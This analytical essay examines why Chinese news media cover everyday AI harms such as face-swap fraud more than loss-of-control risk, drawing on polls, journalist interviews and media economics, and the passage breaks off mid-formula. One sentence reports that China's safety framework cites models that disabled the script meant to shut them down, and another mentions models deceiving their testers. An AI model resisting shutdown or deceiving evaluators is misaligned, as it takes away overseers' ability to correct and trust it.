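A face-swap fraud gives people little reason to doubt AI itself. Police can catch the gang, banks can improve their checks, and everyone else can go on using the technology. A warning that AI may escape human control is harder to separate from the technology, because the danger grows as AI improves. China's leaders, however, are counting on AI for growth. Their outlook is a form of developmentalism, the view that economic and technological growth is the state's first task and the remedy for most problems. An editor who shares this view might treat fraud as a side effect to correct and talk of extinction as an attack on progress.

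Rivalry with the United States could also leave less room for talk of catastrophe. The best-known call in September 2026 to slow AI down came from an American executive who also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, so Chinese readers had an obvious reason to distrust it.

Faith in development and rivalry with the United States explain Chinese hostility to slowing AI well, but they are weaker explanations for why catastrophic risk gets so little coverage, because a person can oppose a slowdown and still take the danger seriously.

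### Development as a kind of safety

At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, Wu Dong, chief engineer of the CAC, called AI "an irreversible trend of our time". Wu said China would keep giving priority to AI in its plan for 2026–30, as Li (2025) reported in *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*. Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, told the same conference that AI had brought risks as well as opportunities and development and security must advance together, according to China Daily (2025).

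Officials usually express this as giving equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, uses the phrase and declares that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. Some legal scholars go further. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang Jianjun 杨建军 and colleagues, 2024), which discusses a possible AI law, calls safety and development a dialectical unity, a Marxist term for two things that seem opposed but depend on each other.

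Another, blunter maxim in Chinese debates about AI is that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity (不发展是最大的不安全). The final word is the negative of *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, so a speaker can use it to describe technological weakness as a safety problem.

The reasoning is roughly that a country with weak AI has to buy it from abroad, and a rival can cut off the supply. Its companies lose markets, and the people who defend its computer networks face attackers with better tools. Growth slows, which leaves less money for pensions, hospitals and the police who chase fraudsters. Caution therefore harms the country even if no AI system ever goes wrong.

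This is a good argument against delaying a useful product to prevent a minor harm, but a poor one against preventing catastrophe, because a country can recover from ten years of slow growth and cannot recover from extinction. Falling behind is the greatest insecurity only if catastrophe is very unlikely or waiting would not make it less likely. A Chinese developmentalist can reasonably argue the second, since American laboratories would presumably carry on if China stopped, and China would face the same danger from a weaker position.

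People who put development first can also take catastrophic risk seriously, as a threat to development. *Avoiding catastrophic risks for healthy development of AI* (2023) presents controlling such risks as a way to ensure AI's "steady and healthy development". It sympathetically interprets that year's international open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments as having the same aim. In *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, a 2025 opinion article for Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the Global Times, Zhang Xin 张欣 listed biased algorithms, privacy leaks, deepfakes, shocks to employment and, last, loss of control over the technology. Zhang also accused certain Western countries of trying to use AI to hold back others.

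*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle since 2017 in which the official balance between growth and control shifts with how advanced China believes its technology is and how its economy is doing. If the media follow policy, they should find catastrophe easier to discuss when China feels confident. That might partly explain the franker official language of 2026, though the Hugging Face break-in and the rapid progress of AI are at least as likely causes.

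### What Chinese respondents tell pollsters

Faith in development would affect news coverage more if readers shared it, and many seem to. *China's Last Bus*, an essay on Chinese attitudes in the magazine Asterisk, cites comparisons from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index and a 2025 report by the accounting firm KPMG and Australian university researchers. The public relations company Edelman published a similar comparison in November 2025.

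| Poll | What respondents said | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index, 2026 | AI is more beneficial than harmful | over 85% | under 45% |
| KPMG, 2025 | They would trust AI's output and share information with it at work | 73% | 52% |
| KPMG, 2025 | They use AI intentionally | 88% | 48% |
| Edelman, 2025 | They trust AI | 87% | 32% |

None of these questions is about catastrophe, and someone who thinks AI does more good than harm may still worry about a small chance of disaster.

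An older survey, from April 2024, asked about extinction. It used student-only online forums to question 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities. Asked about the most likely causes of human extinction, they put AI with the wrong goals last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. About 17% agreed that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and 64% disagreed. In an American poll with very similar wording, 44% thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction.

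But Americans also put AI last when another pollster asked them a nearly identical question about causes of extinction, so the low ranking is not unique to China. The students' answers also depended on which risks they were comparing. When they chose the most worrying risk from AI itself, existential risk got the second most first choices, behind surveillance and ahead of misinformation.

*Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has more recent figures on loss of control. The center surveyed adults online in July and September 2025, with quotas for gender, age, region and urban or rural residence, and kept 2,000 valid responses. Respondents rated 17 threats to China from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The table shows eight of these threats.

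| Threat to China | Average score | Rank of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic competition between the US and China | 3.60 | 1 |
| International financial or economic crisis | 3.30 | 2 |
| Technological blockade and decoupling | 3.28 | 3 |
| False information and manipulation of opinion online | 3.21 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 7 |
| Cross-border organised crime, such as trafficking and fraud | 2.93 | 11 (tied) |
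| Uncontrolled general AI or superintelligence | 2.86 | 13 |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 | 16 |

Survey respondents worried more about foreigners cutting China off from technology than about humans losing control of AI, as we would expect if faith in development and rivalry with the United States shaped their views. But they rated uncontrolled AI above nuclear war and only 0.07 points below organised crime, and about three in ten called it a high or very high threat. So a lack of public concern doesn't easily explain why fraud gets so much more attention in AI news. The comparison is rough, because the crime category included drugs and human trafficking and the question was about threats to China, not to humanity. The survey was also done before the Hugging Face break-in, so it doesn't measure how people felt in late 2026.

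### Optimism and the fear of missing the last bus

The same public that trusts AI also worries about work. ChinaTalk cites a 2025 report in the *People's Daily* in which 71.59% of young respondents were concerned about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology". Only the cost of housing and living worried them more. Because the wording combines employment and AI, some respondents may have been thinking of the weak job market rather than AI. Tencent Research Institute, part of the technology company Tencent, surveyed more than 3,000 internet users in September 2025. Nearly 80% feared that AI would devalue their professional skills, and younger respondents reported more anxiety about their occupations.

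Asterisk's essay explains how such fear could produce answers that look like enthusiasm. In the 1990s, the government closed or restructured many state-owned companies, and more than 24 million workers had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999. In the Tiexi district of Shenyang, in the north-east, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were laid off. Many had depended on their employer for housing, medical care and pensions as well as wages. Meanwhile, people in the Pearl River Delta in the south were getting rich. Seeing this, the people left behind came to believe that only lazy workers had been laid off, and that anyone who couldn't find a new job lacked skill or determination.

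The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush to join each new trend because they think they won't get another chance. They rushed first to learn English, then computer programming. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 retirees and housewives queued outside technology companies to have the AI agent OpenClaw installed. People in those queues could truthfully tell a pollster that AI is beneficial and mean mainly that they were afraid to miss it. Asterisk's essay criticises most surveys for asking questions too simple to separate belief in AI's benefits from fear of missing out.

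openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* looks further back, to the Opium Wars of the nineteenth century, when industrialised foreign powers defeated China. Chinese schoolchildren still learn the saying that backwardness invites beatings, which Asterisk traces to a remark by Stalin that Mao adapted in 1956. Middle-aged technology entrepreneurs told openDemocracy about growing up hungry and eating meat once a year. In the article's view, they fear that AI could return China to poverty and chaos if the country adopts it either too slowly or too fast.

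Both writers rely on history and conversations, so their explanations are plausible but untested. Regional differences would provide a test. If memories of the layoffs matter, people in the north-east should be more likely than people in the Pearl River Delta to combine heavy use of AI with fear of it. Another, simpler reason why job fears have not made Chinese respondents hostile to AI may be that chatbots are less of a threat to jobs that require physical presence. ChinaTalk estimates that 72% of China's workers have such jobs, compared with 47% in the United States.

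Fear of being left behind gives people a reason to read about lost jobs and new tools, but not about extinction, which would affect everyone whether or not they had mastered AI. OpenDemocracy's writer also found that human-level AI does not feel imminent to most people in China. Readers who feel this way could be very anxious about AI and still have little interest in superintelligence.

### Online samples and cautious answers

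Polls like these may exaggerate Chinese optimism. International pollsters usually survey Chinese people online, and their respondents tend to be younger, better educated and more urban than the population as a whole. These polls may miss many of the 451 million people who live in the countryside. Quotas, which the Tsinghua survey used, reduce this problem, but people who volunteer for online surveys may still be more comfortable with technology than those who don't.

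Some respondents may also hide what they think. The government promotes AI, so someone who doubts that a survey is anonymous could decide that it is safer to praise AI. Chinese people who write about AI do take censorship into account. In September 2026, Liu Shengyu 刘胜与, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, described two possible futures on a personal blog. In the happier one, AI leads to communism and a much better standard of living, but Liu broke off the description, worried that the censors would block the post, according to a translation by Irene Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

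Caution probably doesn't explain all the answers, though. Most respondents in the Tencent survey admitted to worrying about their skills, and unemployment is probably a more sensitive subject in China than superintelligence. Self-censorship may well inflate the figures for trust in AI, but it is a less convincing explanation for uncontrolled AI's low score in the Tsinghua survey.

### An American agenda?

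On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed support. Amodei also asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

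The Global Times responded with an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" designed to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Global Times reporters counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and quoted Amodei's prediction that the proposed measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

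A longer article, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), focused on money. Amodei's essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion on the stock market. The company was still buying huge amounts of computing power, and OpenAI had just released a new model. Chinese analysts told the newspaper that compulsory tests and audits would cost established companies relatively little and make it hard for smaller ones to catch up.

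The suspicion about China has a solid basis, since Amodei openly wanted to slow Chinese progress. The suspicion about profit is also reasonable, but a profit motive is little evidence of whether AI is dangerous. Companies that make seat belts benefit from laws requiring them, and driving without one is still dangerous.

Qi Xijia's report for the Global Times, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who oppose a moratorium share the goal of containing China. If both positions count as evidence of that goal, it is hard to imagine an American AI policy that would count as evidence against it.

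All these articles come from the newspaper's English edition, which is largely for foreigners, but similar views circulate in Chinese. In the same blog post, Liu wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Several prominent Chinese outlets covered the post sympathetically. Most comments on the social platforms where technology workers gather supported it, and some users dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism.

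Irene Zhang thinks Chinese commentators underestimate how sincerely Americans hold such beliefs. In her account, political analysts in Beijing search company finances and opinion polls for signs of a coordinated plan against China, and so miss the conviction and disagreements behind American policy. Chinese technologists had thought of American technologists as colleagues with similar hopes, and they are angry to find that some of them see themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

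A year earlier, Dong (2025) had made a more careful version of the argument in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, which Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy republished from China Daily. Dong wondered why rival governments go back to competing after scientists from their countries agree at conferences that AI threatens human survival. Nuclear weapons have measurable effects, such as blast and radiation, but nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction what AI's greatest risk is, so governments and companies can compete to define it.

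According to Dong, the United States, Europe and China each prefer a definition of AI safety that suits their strengths. American talk of "existential risks" from the most advanced models presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europeans emphasise ethics, where they can build on their experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Dong says companies and even academic disciplines also prefer definitions that suit their strengths.

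Dong is probably right that people stress risks that add to their own importance. But we can't tell from this which risks are real, and Dong accepts that calling a risk "constructed" doesn't mean denying it. The theory also applies to everyday harm, because a government with strong police and tight control of the internet looks more capable if people think of AI risk as fraud and rumours. In his essay of 13 September 2026, for instance, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin put threats to social stability first, including deepfakes and influence operations. He did not mention human extinction, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

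The idea of a single American agenda is also doubtful. President Donald Trump dismissed the calls to slow down and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, presents the debate as a struggle among companies, lobbyists and officials over what counts as dangerous, with the public left out. That account fits what happened in September better than the idea of a joint plan against China.

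### Rejecting a slowdown without rejecting the risk

The Global Times accepted that AI posed dangers and used them to argue for cooperation with China. Its long article on the executives acknowledged "legitimate safety concerns" that required global discussion, and its editorial warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

Reports of the government's position can blur this distinction. The Straits Times' column on Chen's essay says China rebuffed what it saw as "fearmongering" after a week of Silicon Valley stoking fears of AI destroying humanity. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun did warn against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" on 14 September, but Guo was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. The remark is therefore weak evidence that the ministry dismisses the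 risk of extinction.

Chinese opinion about slowing AI development is also divided. In the 2024 student survey, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems, and 43% opposed it. Zeng Yi, who argued in the *People's Daily* for slowing down a little, also says in the *China Daily* excerpts that the countries with the most advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. Newspaper editors may find that argument easier to print because it gives the United States the greatest responsibility.

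Other people doubt the danger itself. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report by Lily Kuo, says many people in China find doomsday warnings remote and distinctly Western. Kuo suggests Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. Such confidence in the state would make catastrophe seem less likely. It assumes officials would notice in time and the AI could not resist, but the drafters of China's safety framework cite models that disabled the script meant to shut them down.

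The hopeful view of AI also has official support. In July 2026, Global Times' *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* (2026) discussed a *New York Times* commentary that said Americans see advanced AI as a weapon to guard, while Chinese people see it as a lower-risk source of energy to share and sell. The editorial described this comparison as imprecise but broadly fair. An editor who holds the second view can still report on catastrophic risks, but will probably want the story to end with better safety rules rather than an end to AI development.

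If faith in development and rivalry with the United States shape coverage, Chinese outlets should readily report warnings about losing control of AI when the proposed remedy is testing, regulation or international cooperation, and criticise or ignore them when the remedy is to slow Chinese AI. Coverage in 2026 mostly fits this pattern. But outlets could have published many more stories about the acceptable remedies, so neither explanation accounts for the small number of stories overall.

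Rivalry also does not fully explain the difference, because it affects both countries. American politicians cite competition with China as a reason not to slow down, and American media still covered the September warnings. But those warnings came from American researchers and executives and led American lawmakers to call for new rules. In China, the story was foreign news from a company that wanted to hold China back.

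### Does optimism shape coverage, or coverage optimism?

Editors may publish hopeful stories about AI because their readers are already optimistic, but years of such stories may also make readers optimistic. The government has tried to encourage this optimism by telling the media, in its 2017 AI plan, to build public support for the technology.

Some evidence suggests that public reactions can affect coverage. State media softened their tone on automation after drivers protested about driverless taxis, and their coverage of AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner) changed in a similar way. ChinaTalk found that state media had described the companion industry as entering a "golden period". Their coverage turned to protecting children after Shanghai authorities disciplined a company whose chatbots had produced sexual content harmful to minors. Regulators also acted in that case,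 so the media may have followed them rather than the public.

The Tsinghua survey included an experiment on the opposite effect, that of news on attitudes. Some respondents read news reports about trade between China and the United States before rating the United States out of 100. The average rating was 35.27 after negative reports, 48.05 after positive reports and 49.82 after neutral ones, compared with 40.67 in a control group that read nothing. News can evidently change attitudes, at least briefly. Tone can't be the whole reason, because the neutral reports raised the average slightly more than the positive ones.

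News coverage may influence what Chinese people think about extinction from AI more than whether they like chatbots. Most Chinese respondents in the KPMG report already used AI, so they could judge its usefulness for themselves. Nobody has experience of a superintelligence, and talk of extinction reaches people in China mainly as foreign news. About 80% of respondents in the Tsinghua survey learned about other countries from the news media.

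Chinese optimism about AI predates the best-known warnings about extinction. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, 78% of Chinese respondents thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. Leading scientists issued those warnings in 2023, so editors can't have created this optimism by playing them down. Earlier coverage may still have contributed.

Both could also have the same cause. China had no high-speed railways in 2003 and about 50,000 kilometres in 2025, and many people went straight from cash to paying by phone without owning a bank card. Editors and readers who lived through those changes have reasons of their own to expect good things from new technology.

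The Tsinghua researchers recorded where their respondents get their news, so they could check whether people who rely on central state media worry less about uncontrolled AI than people who read foreign sites. A difference would be hard to interpret, because people who are already worried may look for foreign news. A better test would give randomly chosen Chinese readers articles about losing control of AI and question them again some weeks later. If they worried more about catastrophe but trusted everyday AI as much as before, editors and officials would have less reason to think that such articles undermine support for development.

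## How do newsroom routines and commercial pressures favour stories of everyday harm?

Even an editor who isn't thinking about censors or national strategy may choose a story about face-swap fraud over a warning about superintelligence. The fraud happened yesterday, the police will talk about it, and the story can end with advice readers can use. The warning comes from a scientist whom other scientists dispute, and it could run next week just as well.

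*Navigating the AI Hype* (Kuai, 2025) is the closest look at how Chinese reporters handle AI. Kuai interviewed 18 journalists in Mandarin between February and September 2024, for 40 to 90 minutes each. Eight worked for national outlets, five for provincial ones, two for city newspapers and two for private media, and one was a freelancer. Only two specialised in technology, so most covered AI alongside other subjects.

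Journalists described their AI reporting as event-driven. They wrote about AI when there was a summit, a product launch, a case of misuse or a new regulation. Unlike some self-media accounts, they rarely treated AI as a subject in its own right. A journalist at the online arm of a national broadcaster said the newsroom didn't create topics itself, but covered AI if it was a hot topic at a forum.

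Most of the journalists were hopeful about the technology, and they denied that their coverage was hype, because they thought AI deserved the attention. *Buzz Across Borders* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2025), however, calls the Chinese coverage of ChatGPT a media hype with both global and local causes. When the journalists talked about critical coverage, deepfake fraud was the example that came readily to mind.

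Kuai's questions covered hype, difficulties, policies and guidelines, but none mentioned extinction or loss of control, so the journalists' silence on those subjects is weak evidence that they had not considered them. One, at a legal channel, came fairly close, saying that AI must not develop unchecked because the consequences would be unpredictable. The interviews also ended almost two years before the Hugging Face break-in. They rely on journalists' own descriptions of their choices, which may make the process sound more orderly than it is.

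### What an event gives a reporter

A newsroom needs to do little work to publish a criminal case. The arrest gives the editor a reason to run the story today. A victim, such as the man from a Fuzhou technology company who paid someone impersonating his friend, gives readers someone to identify with. Fake clips and police footage provide pictures, which matter a great deal to broadcasters, and half of Kuai's interviewees worked mainly in video. The police vouch for the facts, so the reporter has less to check. The case can make news again months later, when a court passes sentence.

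| What a reporter needs | Face-swap fraud | Possible future catastrophe | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Arrest, trial, sentence | None | OpenAI's admission on 21 July 2026 |
| A victim | Someone who lost money | Nobody yet | A company |
| Pictures | Fake clips, police footage | Robots from films | Very little to film |
| A source for the facts | The police | Scientists' forecasts | OpenAI |
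| Advice for readers | Phone your friend before you pay | Hardly any | Hardly any |

The break-in gave reporters a date, a victim and a source, and many Chinese outlets covered it. This fits the idea that loss of control had received little coverage more because there was no event to report than because editors were not interested. But Xi's speech came four days before OpenAI's admission, so it is hard to say how much of the coverage was due to the break-in alone.

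People who worry about catastrophic AI risk can give reporters something to cover by publishing an open letter or holding a conference, but the coverage then tends to be about the letter or conference itself. For example, IT Home's report on the Shanghai session that Hinton attended was mainly about the new company commitments.

These pressures also exist outside China. In *The rise and fall of risk reporting*, Kitzinger and Reilly (1997) interviewed journalists and their sources about human genetics research, "false memory syndrome" (the idea that people can sincerely remember abuse that never happened) and mad cow disease. They found that attention to a risk depends partly on its newsworthiness and momentum, but also on journalists' training, competition between sources and how newsrooms divide up their beats. Crime reporters cover fraud and business reporters cover unemployment, but human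 extinction doesn't fall under any obvious beat, so it can easily go unreported.

Journalists can overcome these obstacles if they want to. In the late 1990s, four British newspapers campaigned against the government's policy on genetically modified food, even though they had few of the pictures and concrete details that risk stories usually need. They could do this because their editors had decided to fight a national policy. Chinese editors have much less freedom to make such a decision about AI, so ordinary news routines may limit them more than they limit British editors.

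### Stories that tell readers what to do

One of Kuai's interviewees, a reporter at a local branch of a national news agency, had to write an article on how to tell real videos from AI-generated ones. The reporter interviewed local police and technology companies, who explained the technical signs to look for. Journalism scholars call this a service role, because the reporter helps readers cope with daily life. The sources also have reasons to help, because the police want to prevent fraud and the companies can show off their expertise.

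It is hard to write an article of this kind about superintelligence, because readers can hang up on a suspicious caller but can do almost nothing right away to make human extinction less likely. Chinese columnists also have fewer actions to suggest than American columnists, who can at least encourage readers to write to their representatives in Congress.

A business reporter at a provincial television station told Kuai that journalists there preferred to discuss the negative side of AI constructively, and that scholars who were worried about an outcome could also propose ways to deal with it. Many kinds of everyday harm suit this approach. So do some warnings about loss of control, if the scholar recommends better tests or human approval for important decisions. A scholar who thinks nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence fits less easily.

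### Choosing among experts who disagree

Kuai's interviewees were wary of self-proclaimed AI experts. They valued industry experts for being close to the work, but often preferred academics, who were easier to reach and offered deeper analysis. They looked for experts with credibility, a professional reputation and international recognition. Hinton, Bengio and Yao have all three, so these standards alone would not keep catastrophic risk out of the news.

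Coverage becomes difficult when reputable experts contradict each other. The journalist from the national broadcaster's online arm had heard some experts at forums say that AI was nowhere near human cognition and not yet a threat, while others said that safety was an immediate concern and needed rules. The journalist could not tell who was right. In such cases, the newsroom might leave out some views, and a view that seemed "overly radical" or might be false could be unsuitable for news.

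Many Western reporters would quote both sides, though this can make a crank look as respectable as the experts who reject the crank's theory. But leaving out disputed views is a particular problem for coverage of catastrophic risk, because specialists disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and when it might happen. A fraud case like that of the face-swap gang in Jiaozhou is easier to cover because nobody disputes that the gang existed.

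If journalists applied the same caution evenly, they would also leave out the boldest promises about AI, such as an end to all disease within ten years. They may not do so in practice. Another interviewee said that journalists were inclined to view AI's development positively, and a third said that news tells the truth selectively, with more attention to the benefits. Still, only one of the 18 interviewees spoke of leaving out radical views, and nobody seems to have checked how often Chinese newsrooms do it.

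Reporters' knowledge also affects what they cover. Most of the journalists behind the 23 investigations of algorithms had backgrounds in social or business reporting, according to Sixth Tone. They knew about labour disputes and consumer rights, and they found problems of those kinds. Judging whether a model has deceived its testers takes different training, and people who have it are hard to find and expensive to hire. Meanwhile, newsrooms have been putting more of their resources into apps and social media than into original reporting.

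### Deadlines, investors and angry companies

China's commercial outlets need readers and advertisers, but they also need the state's permission to operate. Stockmann (2012) argues in *Media Commercialization and Authoritarian Rule in China* that market-based media promote regime stability in one-party states such as China. Editors face a hard choice when readers want something that officials dislike, but AI fraud is an easy subject because readers get a crime story with useful advice and officials get publicity for the police.

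VoxDev's *Prosperity without freedom?*, which summarises economic research on Chinese newspapers, reports that papers owned by lower-level governments carry less propaganda than similar papers owned by higher-level ones in the same market and year. The researchers attribute this to local governments caring less about the political benefits of propaganda, some of which go to others. If so, a city tabloid should be more willing than a provincial party paper to print whatever sells, including predictions of catastrophe.

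Most of the evidence on commercial pressure in Kuai's study comes from one interviewee, a technology reporter at a private online outlet. The reporter said that competition was leaving journalists less and less time for each assignment, and that they had to keep producing articles and sometimes lacked the time or energy to do one well. A journalist can quickly turn a police notice about a fraud into an article, but might need weeks to find out whether an AI company's safety tests are any good.

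The same reporter described pressure from companies. After a fairly negative story, the company's public relations staff would contact the journalist at once and try to get it withdrawn. A major story could cause a lot of trouble later. Some outlets may also have taken investment from the technology companies they cover. When the reporter came across inside information about a major Chinese technology company, they would usually first ask a supervisor whether writing about it would create complications. Sixth Tone describes a related conflict of interest, in which newsrooms increasingly ask their journalists to help find corporate clients.

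The state also helps companies fight bad publicity. In 2026, the CAC ran a campaign against the "malicious hyping" of information about businesses. By 19 September, regulators and platforms had removed more than 1.56 million items and penalised over 26,000 accounts, Xinhua reported. Some offenders appear to have been extorting companies. According to the CAC's September notice, four accounts posted false negative information about companies, then demanded business deals and "publicity fees" when the companies asked them to delete it.

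Other cases are closer to ordinary commentary. In an August notice, the CAC announced that it had closed a WeChat account and a Weibo account for distorting companies' business strategies and talking down their prospects around stock market listings and financial results. The September notice also lists accounts that collected negative information about companies and revived old news. The notices give too little detail to show whether these writers were dishonest, and they don't name any AI company. But a blogger would have good reason to hesitate before questioning a Chinese AI laboratory's safety record in the week of its stock market listing.

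Companies press news outlets to avoid stories that could hurt their business, whatever the harm involved. This pressure may discourage an article about a delivery app's treatment of its riders as much as one about an AI laboratory's poor safeguards. Face-swap gangs can't apply it, because they have no public relations staff and buy no advertisements. American AI laboratories have plenty of public relations staff but little influence over Chinese editors, so corporate pressure can't explain why Chinese outlets would avoid covering the risks from American models.

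### Selling the fear of replacement

Some self-media accounts make their money from anxiety about AI. The best-known case is Li Yizhou, an influencer whose doctorate from Tsinghua University was in art design, not AI. Li's 40-episode beginners' course cost 199 yuan and had brought in about 50 million yuan by early 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *In China, a Rush to Learn AI Online*. That would mean roughly 250,000 buyers if they all paid full price.

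Sellers in this market used slogans such as "If you don't learn, others will make money instead". Another influencer summed up Li's style as "If you don't learn AI today, AI will kill you tomorrow", a joke about people's careers rather than human extinction.

After a public backlash, WeChat and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) removed Li's courses. The *Guangming Daily* called for closer scrutiny of the business and a calmer discussion of AI. One customer told Sixth Tone that Li had made money from people's fears, but that the course had taught some practical skills. The customer added that many people wouldn't have noticed AI tools without such sellers.

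AI courses kept selling after the scandal. Caixin Global's *AI Anxiety in China Fuels a Gold Rush in Job Training* (2026) describes a graduate who had trained as a 3D character artist and then saw AI produce professional models in seconds. He found a course through a Douyin livestream, visited the classroom to make sure it wasn't a scam, and paid 20,000 yuan. He later found work as an AI trainer at a large internet company. After being asked about AI in every job interview, another graduate spent 28,800 yuan on a three-month AI filmmaking course.

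Enrolment at a company that trains AI product managers peaked after DeepSeek released a model in early 2025, and again late that year, when AI coding tools made developers fear for their jobs. News about AI's abilities evidently helps to sell courses. The developers' fear has some basis, as Caixin Global reports shrinking demand for software testers and for programmers who do routine work.

Jiexin 介心 (2026), a commentator on ifeng, explains how such sellers can use frightening headlines to sell expensive courses in *那些AI博主到底收割的是哪些人？* ("Who exactly are the AI bloggers fleecing?"). In Jiexin's example, a factory manager who has survived a round of layoffs keeps seeing headlines about 35 jobs that AI will replace, then sees an advertisement for a trial course at 39.9 yuan. Buyers join a WeChat group, where fake students post their earnings, and are told that the real secrets are in an advanced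 course for 1,999 yuan. The next offer is personal coaching for 18,999 yuan. Jiexin gives no data on how many people reach each stage, and the manager is probably a typical case rather than a real person.

The later stages matter because sales of the trial course may not cover the cost of advertising. In an invented example, a seller spends 5 yuan on advertising for each of 1,000 people who join on WeChat, or 5,000 yuan in total. If 100 of them buy the trial course, the seller takes in 3,990 yuan, which is 1,010 yuan less than the advertising cost. If ten of those buyers go on to the advanced course and one pays for coaching, total revenue rises to 42,979 yuan.

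Sellers of AI courses need readers to fear something that a course seems able to prevent. Losing a job to someone who uses AI better fits that description, but human extinction doesn't, since learning to use a chatbot wouldn't prevent it. Accounts funded by advertising have a different incentive, because they earn money from attention whether or not readers can do anything about the danger.

Douyin and WeChat now put some limits on this trade by requiring sellers of educational products to have a registered company and physical premises.

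### A general pattern or a Chinese one?

News routines explain quite well why everyday harms lead coverage of AI risk. Reporters almost everywhere need dates, victims and sources, and everyday harms also lead in English-language news from 27 countries. Because these routines are so widely shared, they can't explain much of any difference between China and other countries unless commercial pressures are stronger in China, which they may be. A technology reporter at a national broadcaster told Kuai that European and American media were more willing to spend money on investigations. But one reporter's impression can't establish how large the gap is, and many Western newsrooms are short of money too.

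Commercial motives don't clearly favour everyday harm, because doomsday headlines can attract clicks. Kuai says journalists who want to entertain might sensationalise doomsday scenarios to keep people reading, but didn't measure how often they do. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), which introduces a special issue on the subject, traces hype partly to journalism's own norms and partly to digital media's algorithms and the technology elite's promises. These influences aren't limited to China or to positive news.

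Chinese portals and platforms know how many people open each article, so they could compare readership of stories about fraud and extinction. If extinction stories drew more readers per article and editors still published few of them, the reason would have to be political or professional rather than commercial. Researchers don't seem to have obtained these figures.

These pressures would lead a Chinese editor to publish some alarming stories about catastrophe but investigate very few. Translating an American scientist's warning takes an hour or two, and no local company will complain. Investigating a Chinese laboratory takes someone with technical training weeks and may offend an investor. The most serious warnings in Chinese media would therefore come mostly from abroad, as they did in 2026, even if officials had never expressed a preference about the coverage.

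## Does attention to everyday harm reduce concern about catastrophe?

Coverage of AI fraud could reduce coverage of catastrophic risk, readers' concern about it, or both. An editor might drop a report on superintelligence to make room for a face-swap fraud case, while readers who already feared superintelligence remained afraid. Or an outlet might print both stories, and a reader worried about an elderly parent's savings might stop caring about the more distant danger. Research on other subjects suggests that attention to one threat does reduce attention to others, but there is much less evidence that worry about one reduces worry about others. Nobody seems to have tested either effect with AI news in China.

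### Competition for news space

*Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) described agenda-setting, the process by which some issues come to seem more important than others, as a zero-sum game in which one issue rises only if another falls. American network newscasts ran about 22 minutes excluding commercials, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of *The New York Times* usually carried seven or eight. Zhu called this fixed space the "news-pie". Audience attention is also limited, since people named no more than four or five important issues on average, even when pollsters let them name as many as they liked.

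When a news bulletin runs more stories about AI fraud, it has to drop others, but those could be about floods or football. Fraud would displace catastrophic AI risk in particular only if editors had something like a quota for AI stories, and a fixed quota is unlikely because AI coverage has grown. *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of major American publications in which AI was the subject of one article in 1,150 in 2012 and one in 200 since 2022. At those rates, an outlet that publishes 23,000 articles a year would have gone from 20 AI articles to 115. Stories about fraud and extinction could therefore both increase and displace subjects unrelated to AI. These figures are American, but Allaham and colleagues also cite studies from several countries that found a sharp increase in AI coverage.

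Zhu considered the objection that news coverage can expand to include more issues. Cable channels such as CNN had already added hours of news, but Zhu saw little evidence that they covered more issues as a result, and doubted that audiences could follow more. Chinese news sites still have room for only one top story, and a reporter who spends a week on police cases can't spend that week on AI laboratories. If coverage of fraud does displace coverage of catastrophic risk, the effect should be strongest on front pages, in broadcast bulletins and in small newsrooms.

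Zhu's own test was about the audience. It used a model in which coverage of an issue wins over people who were concerned about something else, while coverage of rival issues draws people away:

change in concern = *b* × (*M* × *Q*) − *c* × (*N* × *P*)

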